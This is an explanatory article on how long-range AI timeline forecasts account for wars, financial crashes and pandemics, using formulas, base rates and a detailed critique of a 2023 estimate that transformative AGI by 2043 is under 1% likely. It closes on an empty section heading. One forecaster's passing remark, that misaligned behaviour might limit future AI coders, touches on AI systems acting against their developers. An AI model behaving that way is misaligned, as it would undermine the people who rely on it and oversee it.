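# Subjective Probabilities for Wars, Crashes and Other Shocks in Long-Range AI Forecasts

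## How the chance of a shock enters a technology forecast

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated level of ability. A forecaster might put 50% on arrival by 2035 and 80% on arrival by 2050. The milestone might be software that replaces a company's programmers, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. A war, a financial crash or a pandemic could change the arrival date, so the forecaster has to decide how likely these events are and how to combine their probabilities with the rest of the forecast.

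In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort existing methods into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models that project computing power, and trend extrapolation, which extends a measured past rate of change. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) write in *Forecasting AI Progress* that trend extrapolation is probably the most widely used statistical technique. They cite a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other early forecasts of AI did badly, perhaps because their targets had no agreed measure comparable to a chess rating.

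A trend widely used today comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Between 2019 and 2025 that length doubled about every seven months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of a working month (167 hours) takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at that pace. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) cites a doubling time of 3.5 months for METR's data from 2024 onward, which would shorten this to just over two years.

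Neither calculation includes the chance of a war. Extrapolation assumes that the process behind the trend will continue, which Sarma and colleagues list as the method's main limitation. A macro-shock is a rare event large enough to disrupt a whole economy or supply chain, such as a major war, a financial crash or a severe pandemic. It can delay a technology without making the technical problems any harder, by cutting off chips, money or staff for a few years. If the delay pushes the technology's arrival past the date in question, the result is called derailment.

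### Three practices

Some forecasters put a rough probability on a shock and multiply it into the forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), for example, multiplies ten probabilities, three of which are the separate chances that wars, pandemics and severe depressions do not derail progress. The numbers are guesses, but readers can see them, dispute them and substitute their own.

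Other forecasters exclude shocks by assumption. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. Their headline forecast is conditional on there being no pandemic, nuclear war, solar flare, deliberate slowdown or significant supply-chain disruption. A conditional forecast is fine as long as the condition is reported with it, but even forecasters lose track of the condition. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, while some of the three had explicitly assumed the opposite. They now forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

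The remaining practice is to adjust the final answer by judgement, to allow for whatever the model leaves out. Forecasters call the result an all-things-considered forecast. In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. Jurkovic's forecast moved from 2027 to 2028. Both forecasters named geopolitics and macroeconomics among the outside influences they considered, but did not say how many months they allowed for either. Looking back in 2026, Lifland explained his adjustment by unknown flaws in the model. The published figures do not show how much of his delay, if any, was for wars and crashes.

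### The formula

Multiplying a shock in takes three quantities. Let F be the chance that the technology arrives by a given date if no shock occurs, s the chance that a shock strikes in time to matter, and d the delay probability, which is the chance that the shock, once it happens, causes derailment. Then:

overall chance = F × (1 − s × d)

The probability that a shock occurs and derails the technology is s × d, and in that case the technology misses the date. If no shock occurs, or one occurs but does too little harm to derail the technology, it arrives by the date with probability F.

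People often think about shocks year by year, so s usually has to come from an annual hazard h, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − h)^n, so

s = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Multiplying the annual hazard h by the number of years n gives a good approximation of the cumulative probability s only when the product is small. For a 2% hazard over fifty years, it gives 100%, while the correct figure is 63.6%. To convert a cumulative probability back to an annual hazard, use h = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n). A forecaster who puts 20% on a war within ten years implies an annual hazard of about 2.2%, if the risk is the same every year.

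Suppose F is 50% over ten years, the hazard is 2% a year, and half of all shocks would cause derailment. Then s = 1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%, and the overall chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.183 × 0.5) = 45.4%. With a hazard of 4%, s rises to 33.5% and the overall chance falls to 41.6%.

The formula is correct only if shocks are independent of the speed of progress, and they may not be. Rapid progress could provoke a conflict between states, which would make shocks more common in the futures where the technology was about to arrive. A crash might instead follow from disappointment with AI, and would then mostly happen in futures where AI was going to miss the date anyway. In the example, the forecast probability would be 40.9% if every shock happened in futures where the technology would otherwise have arrived in time, and would stay at 50% if every shock happened in the others.

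A second assumption is that a shock never speeds up the technology's arrival, though a government at war might spend more on AI. If a is the chance that a shock brings forward an arrival that would otherwise have missed the date, this possibility adds (1 − F) × s × a to the total. With a at 10%, the total rises from 45.4% to 46.3%.

F also has to be free of shocks, which is hard to ensure. METR's series from 2019 to 2025 includes the COVID-19 pandemic, so a forecaster who extends it has already built one pandemic into F, to whatever extent it slowed the field. Applying the full reduction for pandemics as well would be double-counting. Each independent kind of shock gets its own factor (1 − s × d), so a long list of disasters can lower the total substantially even if each reduction is modest.

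### When an error in the hazard matters

Doubling the hazard lowered the forecast in the example by 3.8 percentage points. The effect is small because s did not quite double, rising by 15.2 points, and only a quarter of that rise reached the forecast. Half the shocks do no lasting harm, and in half of the remaining cases the technology would not have arrived by the date even without a shock.

Disagreement about F matters far more. If one forecaster puts F at 30% and another at 70%, then with the 2% hazard their overall figures are 27.3% and 63.6%. Published forecasts show gaps of this kind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think it likely that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this at under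 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real work. A date this close also leaves little time for a shock. Over fourteen months, a 2% annual hazard gives a 2.3% chance of a shock, which with d at 50% lowers F by only about a hundredth of its value.

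The hazard matters more over long horizons, and when a shock almost always causes derailment. With F held at 50%:

| Horizon | Delay probability | Overall chance, 2% hazard | Overall chance, 4% hazard | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 90% | 41.8% | 34.9% | 6.9 |
| 30 years | 50% | 38.6% | 32.3% | 6.3 |
| 30 years | 90% | 29.5% | 18.2% | 11.3 |

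The effect of a shock also depends on when in the period the technology would otherwise arrive. Suppose a shock early in a ten-year window delays the field by three years. If the possible arrival dates are spread evenly over the window, only those in the last three years slip past the deadline, and d is 30%. If they are spread evenly over the second half, d is 60%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* treats even a short delay as a threat to meeting its deadline because it places any arrival before 2043 most probably in the final five years. An early arrival is safer because there is less time for a shock to occur before it, and because a delay is less likely to push it past the deadline.

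Another reason dates late in a distribution are sensitive is that the curve of cumulative probability tends to be steep around the median and flat further out, where a small loss of probability moves a date a long way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's model gave Halstead a 70% chance by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035, of an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, a gain of about four points a year. He thought this too confident and wrote down 60% and 80%. Between those dates, a cut of ten points moves a date by about two and a half years.

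Halstead made his cuts for technical reasons and "other unknown unknowns", not to allow for wars, and his whole forecast is conditional on the fastest feasible progress. But the cuts show how adjusting by feel differs from multiplying. He took off about 14% of the model's probability at the earlier date and 11% at the later one. A 2% hazard with d at 50% would take off about 3% by 2030 and 8% by 2035, because a longer wait leaves more time for a shock. A forecaster who allows for shocks by judgement could at least check that the allowance grows with the horizon.

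### Base rates, calibration and scores

A hazard estimate usually starts from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a chosen set of comparable past cases. Two major wars in a century suggest a hazard of 2% a year. Under a broader definition of "major" there might be four, which would double the estimate. Small counts are a worse problem. If a process has produced two events in a hundred years, a standard 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from about 0.2% to about 7% a year. In the ten-year example, the overall chance is 49.5% at the low end of that interval and 37.1% at the high end. A twofold error in the hazard is tolerable, but the error for rare events can easily be larger.

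Trust in a forecaster's probabilities should depend partly on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match the frequencies of the events. If someone gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a weather forecaster who gave the yearly frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

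Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Each is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (Brier's original version sums over both possible outcomes and so comes out twice as large.) The logarithmic score, in the form used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better in both cases, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic one. For three people forecasting a war in the coming year, the scores would be:

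| Probability given to war | Brier, no war | Brier, war | Logarithmic, no war | Logarithmic, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.960 | 0.020 | 3.91 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.30 |

If the true chance is 10%, the person who says 10% has the best expected score under either rule, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize the other forecasters. On the Brier score, someone who said 0.1% has an expected score of 0.0998, barely worse than the accurate forecaster's 0.09. On the logarithmic score, the expected scores are 0.69 and 0.33. The choice of rule therefore determines whether a reckless "almost never" is penalized much for tail events, which are outcomes far from the expected range that a forecast gives a small probability. In a year without a war, the three Brier scores are within a hundredth of each other, and it takes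 a great many questions to tell such forecasters apart.

Here, a calibrated method is a procedure, statistical or based on human judgement, whose stated uncertainty someone has checked against outcomes. An example is the empirical prediction interval, a range built from the errors of earlier forecasts of the same kind. AGI timelines have not been checked this way. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so there is no outcome to check forecasts against, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They also cite an analysis of 95 past AI predictions in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

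Wars, crashes and pandemics have happened often enough to provide some historical evidence for estimating s, the probability of a shock, though that evidence is thin. There is hardly any evidence for the delay probability, because it concerns the effect of a shock on an industry that has existed at its present size for only a few years.

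## A 2023 estimate that multiplies in war, pandemic and depression

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that asked, among other things, how likely AGI was to arrive by 2043. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, argued for 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They gave a probability for each macro-shock and explained where each number came from.

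The estimate is low partly because it uses a demanding definition of AGI. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour, including training and any robot bodies, and they required large-scale use before 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person would not qualify if it cost too much to run, and neither would a cheap AI that could do only half of human work. They call AI that meets these requirements "transformative AGI".

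They split the path to it into ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
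| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps bring the combined probability down to about 1% before any shocks are included, mostly because of the cost step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AGI with the computing needs of a human brain would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. Costs therefore had to fall by a factor of about 100,000, and they expected better hardware to cut them by a factor of at most 100 within fifteen years.

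Later progress has tested some of the paper's technical premises. In 2023 the paper argued that AI algorithms still lacked something fundamental, and it cited the unreliability of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The length of software tasks that AI can complete kept growing in 2025, on or somewhat above its earlier trend, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). That is evidence against a levelling-off soon after GPT-4. The paper also projected the data-center revenue of the chip designer Nvidia growing at 50% a year to $36 trillion in 2042, a scenario it treated as aggressive. That path implies about $55 billion for 2026. *Fortune* reported data-center revenue of $89 billion for a single quarter in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Revenue is therefore far above the projection,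 though it doesn't show whether factories can keep up for another sixteen years.

Nobody has yet built a system that meets the contest's definition, so the cost estimate remains untested in its original form. Expert opinion has shifted erratically. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes a swing towards short timelines around the start of 2025, a swing back later that year, and a rush of predictions in early 2026 that AI would soon improve explosively. A reader who now rejects the technical steps in the 2023 estimate can still learn from how it handled shocks.

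### War

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they are not experts on war, and they lean on other people's forecasts. Most of the weight falls on Taiwan, where factories made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019. In July 2021 six superforecasters, people selected for a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 14% to a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. (How the Taiwan forecasts turned out belongs to the section on major war.)

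The authors assumed a constant hazard to extend the five-year risk to fifteen years. This gives a total risk of 1 − 0.86^3 = 36%, or about 3% a year.

The fifteen-year risk depends heavily on this assumption. It would be about 26% if the hazard halved after the first five years, and about 53% if it doubled. The paper lists reasons the hazard might change, including Xi Jinping's order that China's military be able to take Taiwan by 2027. The event in the question also differs from the event that matters for AI, since a clash at sea could kill a hundred people and leave every chip factory running.

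The paper applies the same method to an annual poll of international relations scholars. In three successive years, 6%, 11% and 7% of respondents predicted that China would use force against Taiwan in the next year. If those shares were annual probabilities, the risk over fifteen years would be 71%. But the share of scholars who predict a war is not the probability that any of them assigns to one. If every scholar put the chance at 10%, none would predict a war, and the method would give a risk of zero. The paper offers this reading tentatively but uses 71% as the top of its range for Taiwan.

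For a wider war, they found forecasts of 20% to 45% on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post predictions, but gave them little credence because no money was at stake. They put more trust in the median forecast of about thirty superforecasters and specialists on Sanders's own team in a forecasting tournament, which was a 2% chance of a nuclear war killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

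The authors took the last steps by judgement. Because they had lived through about 35 years of relative peace, they leaned towards the low end, roughly 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then raised the total, arguing that a rival state might attack if it saw the United States close to AGI, and settled on a 40% chance of severe war, which they called a "subjective judgment call". They describe this last adjustment as substantial, but its size depends on how the two wars overlap. If the risks were independent, they would combine to 37% and the increase would be three points, whereas if every global war began over Taiwan, the combined risk would be 30% and the increase ten points.

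The 75% probability of delay is also a judgement. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, had said that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant supplies and software support from abroad. The authors expected moving production to other factories to take years. The remaining 25% covers wars that stay limited or start too late to matter. The chance that a war derails transformative AGI is therefore 40% × 75% = 30%, which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding this.

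### Pandemics

The authors treated natural and engineered pandemics separately. For natural ones, they used *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), which draws on the record of past epidemics, to derive an annual hazard of about 1% for a pandemic as severe as the 1918 Spanish flu, or 18% over twenty years. They put the chance of derailment at 5%. They don't state the probability that such a pandemic would cause a delay, but these two figures imply about 27%. They justify a low value by arguing that progress towards AGI should also speed up vaccines and other countermeasures.

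The paper's table of forecasts wrongly gives 66.8% as the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 within twenty years, at a hazard of 2% a year. That figure is 0.98^20, the chance that no such pandemic happens. The correct figure is 33.2%. The error does not appear to affect the paper's estimate, which is based on the rarer, more severe kind of pandemic.

Engineered pandemics have no comparable record, so the estimates rest on opinion. A 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks put the probability of an engineered pandemic killing over a billion people by 2100 at 10%, or about 2% by 2042 at a constant hazard. The tournament team's 3% by 2050 also comes to about 2%. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of human extinction from an engineered pandemic at 3% over a century. The authors converted this to 0.6% over twenty years and multiplied by ten, assuming that a pandemic bad enough to derail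 AGI is ten times as likely as one that kills everyone.

This left them with a range of 2% to 6%. They considered halving it, because some pandemics would come after AGI, and doubling it, because better AI and biotechnology would help attackers. They compromised on 5%. Their summary puts the risk of a severe engineered pandemic at about 3%, so they rate derailment as more likely than the pandemic itself, which only the upward adjustment for AI can explain. With a 95% chance of avoiding derailment by each kind of pandemic, the chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%.

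### Depression

The authors base the depression figure on one case, the Great Depression, which they count as the only slump in American history that clearly slowed technology, judging by a fall of more than 40% in patent applications. One event in about 200 years gives a base rate of 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over twenty years. They assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives a 5% chance of derailment and a 95% chance of avoiding it.

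With only one event, the standard 95% confidence interval for the rate is very wide, from about 0.01% to 2.8% a year. The chance of a depression over twenty years could then be anywhere from 0.25% to 43%. If half of depressions cause derailment, the factor could be anywhere from 78% to nearly 100%. The paper's 95% factor is reasonable as a single number, but 85% would also have been consistent with the history.

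| Shock | Chance of the event | Delay probability | Chance of avoiding derailment | Where the inputs came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40% | 75% | 70% | Cited forecasts, then judgement; delay by judgement |
| Natural pandemic | 18% | 27% (implied) | 95% | Record of past epidemics; delay by judgement |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% to 6% | Not stated | 95% | Cited opinions, adjusted by judgement |
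| Depression | 10% | 50% | 95% | One historical case; delay assumed |

The sources are strongest on how likely a shock is to occur. The authors had no forecasts or data to cite on how likely it is to cause enough delay, only arguments about supply chains and vaccines.

### What the shocks do to the total

The three factors have little effect on the conclusion. Together they multiply the estimate by 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.60. Someone who thought wars, pandemics and depressions could not delay AI would remove them and get 0.67% instead of 0.40%, and the paper's title would still be true. Doubling all three chances of derailment gives 0.19%, and halving them gives 0.53%. By comparison, removing the cost step alone raises the answer to 2.5%.

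The shocks lower this forecast only slightly because the technical steps have already made it so small. The same factor of 0.60 would cut a 50% forecast to 30%. Any error in the estimate for war would therefore shift a forecast that started at 50% by more percentage points than it would this one.

### Links between disasters

In an online debate after the paper appeared, a reader suspected that its estimate double-counted some risks. The First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War seem causally linked, and a war could also lead to the release of an engineered disease. If several disasters occur in the same possible futures, a forecaster who multiplies separate factors subtracts those futures more than once.

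The authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seemed fairly independent to them, and that they had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not occur. They added that a single combined category would not help much, because a forecaster would still have to build it from the separate rates.

It is possible to work out how much this dispute could change. Keep the separate chances of derailment at 30% for war, 10% for pandemics and 5% for depressions, and vary only the overlap:

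| Relation between the derailments | Chance of avoiding all three | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one in the same future | 55% | 0.37% |
| Independent | 60% | 0.40% |
| Pandemics and depressions derail AGI only where a war does too | 70% | 0.47% |

As long as the separate risks stay the same, the result stays within this range however the risks depend on one another. If disasters cluster, the critic is right about the direction of the error, but the error is at most 0.07 of a percentage point. A forecaster who starts at 50% would end between 27.5% and 35%, a more noticeable spread.

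The reply about conditions is sound in principle, because if each probability already assumes that the earlier disasters have not derailed progress, multiplying them is exact even when the disasters are closely linked. But the inputs probably do not meet this standard. The depression rate, for instance, comes from two centuries of history, without excluding slumps that a war or an epidemic may have caused.

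### Links between disasters and AI progress

Another criticism was that the shock figures don't fit the future they are supposed to describe. They apply to a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI, where, according to the fifth step, chip production has grown enormously. New factories would presumably be spread across many countries, so an invasion of Taiwan would do less damage. The authors agreed that this was a strong point and said they might have relied too much on where factories are now. A similar doubt applies to depressions, since an economy in which AI is taking over much of the work may be less prone to them than the economy of the 1930s. The authors did not concede this point, saying that history remains the better guide until AGI is cheap.

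The same critic found the timing confusing, because if the technical steps succeed only just before 2043, a war has almost no time to interrupt them. The authors replied that they did not intend the steps to be in chronological order. Their calculation has the form F × (1 − s × d) from the previous section, where F comes from the technical steps, so a war in 2030 can count.

The authors raised their estimate of the risk of war because rivals would feel threatened by AGI, which they expected to arrive late in the period. They said expensive early versions could provoke a conflict before cheap ones arrived. Even so, the extra risk would fall mostly in the later years, when a war would have less time to interrupt progress but a short delay would be enough to miss the deadline. The paper contains no year-by-year calculation to show how these effects balance.

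### Shocks that speed AI up

Each of the three shock factors can only lower the final probability. Several readers thought this was one-sided, because a conflict over Taiwan might start a government race for AGI comparable to the race to build nuclear weapons. One reader thought there was about a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began by 2030.

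Another critic added three possibilities missing from the calculation: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. He gave each a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 if it would not otherwise arrive by then. This raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%, or to about 3% if each chance is only 1%.

In about 99% of the paper's futures, AGI misses the deadline. A shock that delays AGI can affect only the remaining 1%, while a shock that speeds it up can affect nearly all futures. If a war, using the paper's 40% chance of one, had a one in a hundred chance of bringing forward an AGI that would otherwise have come too late, this would add 0.4 percentage points and double the final estimate. The whole war factor, with its 75% probability of delay, subtracts only 0.17 points.

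The critic admitted that his own figures had a weakness. If most of those futures miss the deadline by decades, a shock would have to speed AGI up a great deal to bring it in on time, while a much smaller delay could make it late, so even 1% may be too high. Nobody in the debate had a way to tell 1% from 0.1%, and the answer depends on which is right. The authors conceded that they had assigned no explicit probability to such scenarios, that including them gives much higher numbers, and that it was very reasonable to include them. This concession weakens the 0.4% estimate more than any dispute over the risk of war.

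### The charge against multiplying many stages

A forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps at 60% each, for example, multiply to 0.6%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and readers immediately raised it as an objection to the paper.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this charge and discuss whether their framework is a trick. They recall that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming he had to pass six stages, each with a 50% chance. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of passing the sixth is above 50%. They say they avoided this error by using conditional probabilities. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, assumes a world where AGI algorithms exist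 and investors know it, and would otherwise be much lower. Sanders made the same point to a reader who thought they had merely extended past rates, replying that they had assumed early AGI would rapidly accelerate both progress and investment.

They also deny that they overlooked parallel paths. They meant their steps to be generic, without assuming a particular algorithm. They firmly assume only that transformative AGI before 2043 would run on conventional chips powered by electricity and made in expensive factories.

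These replies don't answer a subtler version of the objection, which is that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, for example, and a more intelligent machine can manage with a clumsier body. One critic compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities exceeds its average by calculating the chance that all five exceed their own averages. That calculation gives one chance in 32, while the true chance is one in two. Conditional probabilities don't fix this, because they still require every step to meet its own threshold.

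The estimate allows for some compensation. The 46% is an average over seven levels of need, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to more than a billion. The chance of success is 98% at the lowest level and under 1% at the highest, so the calculation accounts for efficient software. It accounts less for trade-offs between steps, and it treats war as a separate hurdle, although war is one more thing that makes the other steps harder.

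The best way to judge the method would be by its past results, but the debate produced very few. One participant said that businesses forecast sales fairly well by multiplying the rates at which customers move from one stage of a purchase to the next. But a business can measure each rate on thousands of earlier customers. Sanders has a good record in forecasting competitions, including a top prize in the SciCast technology tournament, where he finished fifteenth among about 10,000 registered participants. Most of his forecasts there covered months or a few years, so they are some evidence of good judgement but almost no evidence about the accuracy of ten-step forecasts over two decades.

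### Later and earlier deadlines

The authors also applied their framework to 2100, to show that it can produce a high number, and got 41%. The probabilities of most technical steps rise to between 75% and 99%, and the step about learning faster than humans is removed because there would be time to train AGI at human speed. The chance of avoiding derailment rises to 90% for wars, 95% for pandemics and 98% for depressions. The result shows that a framework with ten stages need not give a tiny answer, but it doesn't answer the objection about compensation, since the 2100 calculation has the same structure.

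The 2100 figures also show why the probability of a severe war cannot stand in for the probability that war derails AGI. At a constant hazard, a 40% risk of severe war over twenty years becomes about 86% by 2100. The paper nevertheless lowers the chance that war derails AGI from 30% to 10%, because an industry that loses ten or twenty years in the middle of the century still has time to recover. The implied chance that a severe war, if it occurs, delays AGI past the deadline falls from 75% to about 12%. The shocks have a smaller proportional effect than in the 2043 forecast, multiplying the total by 0.84, but they lower the 2100 estimate by eight percentage points, from 49%, compared with a quarter of a point for 2043.

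When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%, "without much thought". He reasoned that the extra ten years would give more time to build factories, collect training data and recover from rare setbacks. He pictured the cumulative probability as an S-curve that starts very low and then rises faster. It would eventually flatten, because a long wait would suggest that some necessary ingredient is hard to find. He thought the twenty-year mark might come before the steep part.

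The paper advises the reverse adjustment for short timelines, saying that anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years "may want to substantially reduce our forecasts of derailment". It gives no replacement figures, but its hazards allow a rough estimate. If each risk is spread evenly over the twenty years and the delay probabilities stay the same, the combined factor rises from 0.60 to 0.77 for a ten-year horizon and 0.88 for a five-year one. A forecaster who gives 50% to arrival within five years, if no shock occurs, would then end at 44%, compared with 30% using the original 0.60.

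## AI timelines that assume no major disruption

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave separate probabilities for wars, pandemics and depressions. Most AI forecasts leave such events out, either by a stated assumption or by an adjustment that outsiders cannot inspect. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, has done both, and its frequent public revisions show how each practice works over time.

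The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its authors did not expect every detail of the story to come true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop. The numerical forecasts are in appendices, and the timelines appendix is Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive.

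Its dates assume "no large-scale catastrophes", "no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant supply chain disruptions". An invasion of Taiwan would presumably count as a supply-chain disruption. The list does not include a financial crash, though one that cut off investment could delay AI as much as a chip shortage.

### How the 2025 forecast extends a trend

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models starts from METR's measurements. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need to complete ten-year tasks on an extended version of METR's tests, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Both expected the length of tasks AI could complete to double every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the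 faster recent one.

At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant pace, this would take 73 months and put the superhuman coder in 2031. Jurkovic's lower requirement takes ten doublings, or 45 months, which would move the date to the end of 2028.

But the pace may not be constant. Lifland put 45% on a constant pace, 45% on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% on each taking 10% longer. If the doublings get shorter, his 16.3 doublings take only 37 months. The intervals of 4.5 months, 4.05 months and so on never add up to more than 45 months, so on this assumption AI could handle tasks of any length before 2029. If the doublings get longer, reaching ten-year tasks takes 14 years.

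The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It also accounts for AI speeding up its own development along the way. Lifland's median was 2027.

The other model starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. It predicts when AI will match the best human scores and then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases and work without automatic feedback. Lifland's middle estimates for these gaps add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress. They include 5.5 months for unforeseen technical gaps, but the model has no explicit allowance for a war.

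In May 2025 Lifland revised both models in response to feedback, which moved one median from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030. The forecasters later found a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research, and they estimated that it had shifted the median by about nine months.

### What the adjustments contain

In April 2025 Lifland adjusted his models' dates to 2030, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who also took part, moved theirs from 2032 to 2033. The reasons included "geopolitics and macroeconomics", which is hard to reconcile with the forecast's exclusion of events such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

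AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the two earlier models with one. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model still extends METR's trend, but it allows for growth in computing power to slow as the industry reaches limits on chips, investment and energy. This covers a gradual slowdown, but the group's description doesn't mention a sudden stop, such as a crash or a blockade might cause. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier ones, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research, and less because of new evidence about AI.

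With Lifland's inputs, the model's median was late 2030. He moved the median to mid-2032 and raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His two main reasons were that the model probably had flaws he had not found and that a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model assumed. He gave the same two reasons in August 2026, and neither is a war, a crash or a pandemic.

His co-authors' reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were also technical. Kokotajlo set his median one month earlier than the model's, because the world seemed to be following the AI 2027 scenario at about 75% of its speed. Halstead set his later, partly because unreliable reasoning or misaligned behaviour might limit AI coders even once they had the technical skill.

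In its published explanations, the group therefore does not attribute any identifiable part of an adjustment to a macro-shock. In August 2026 it decided to forecast the fastest feasible progress because it thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

The stated condition has changed several times, and so has the milestone:

| Forecast | Milestone | Lifland's final median | Condition |
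|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | No catastrophe, slowdown or supply-chain disruption |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | Unclear, as the group later conceded |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

In August 2026, Lifland's 90th percentile for the automated coder was October 2070, compared with January 2050 for Halstead and April 2030 for Kokotajlo. All three dates assume the fastest feasible progress, so the extra decades in Lifland's range reflect doubts about the technology, not wars or other shocks. Readers who worry about such shocks still have to allow for them separately.

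### The case for intuition, and titotal's criticism

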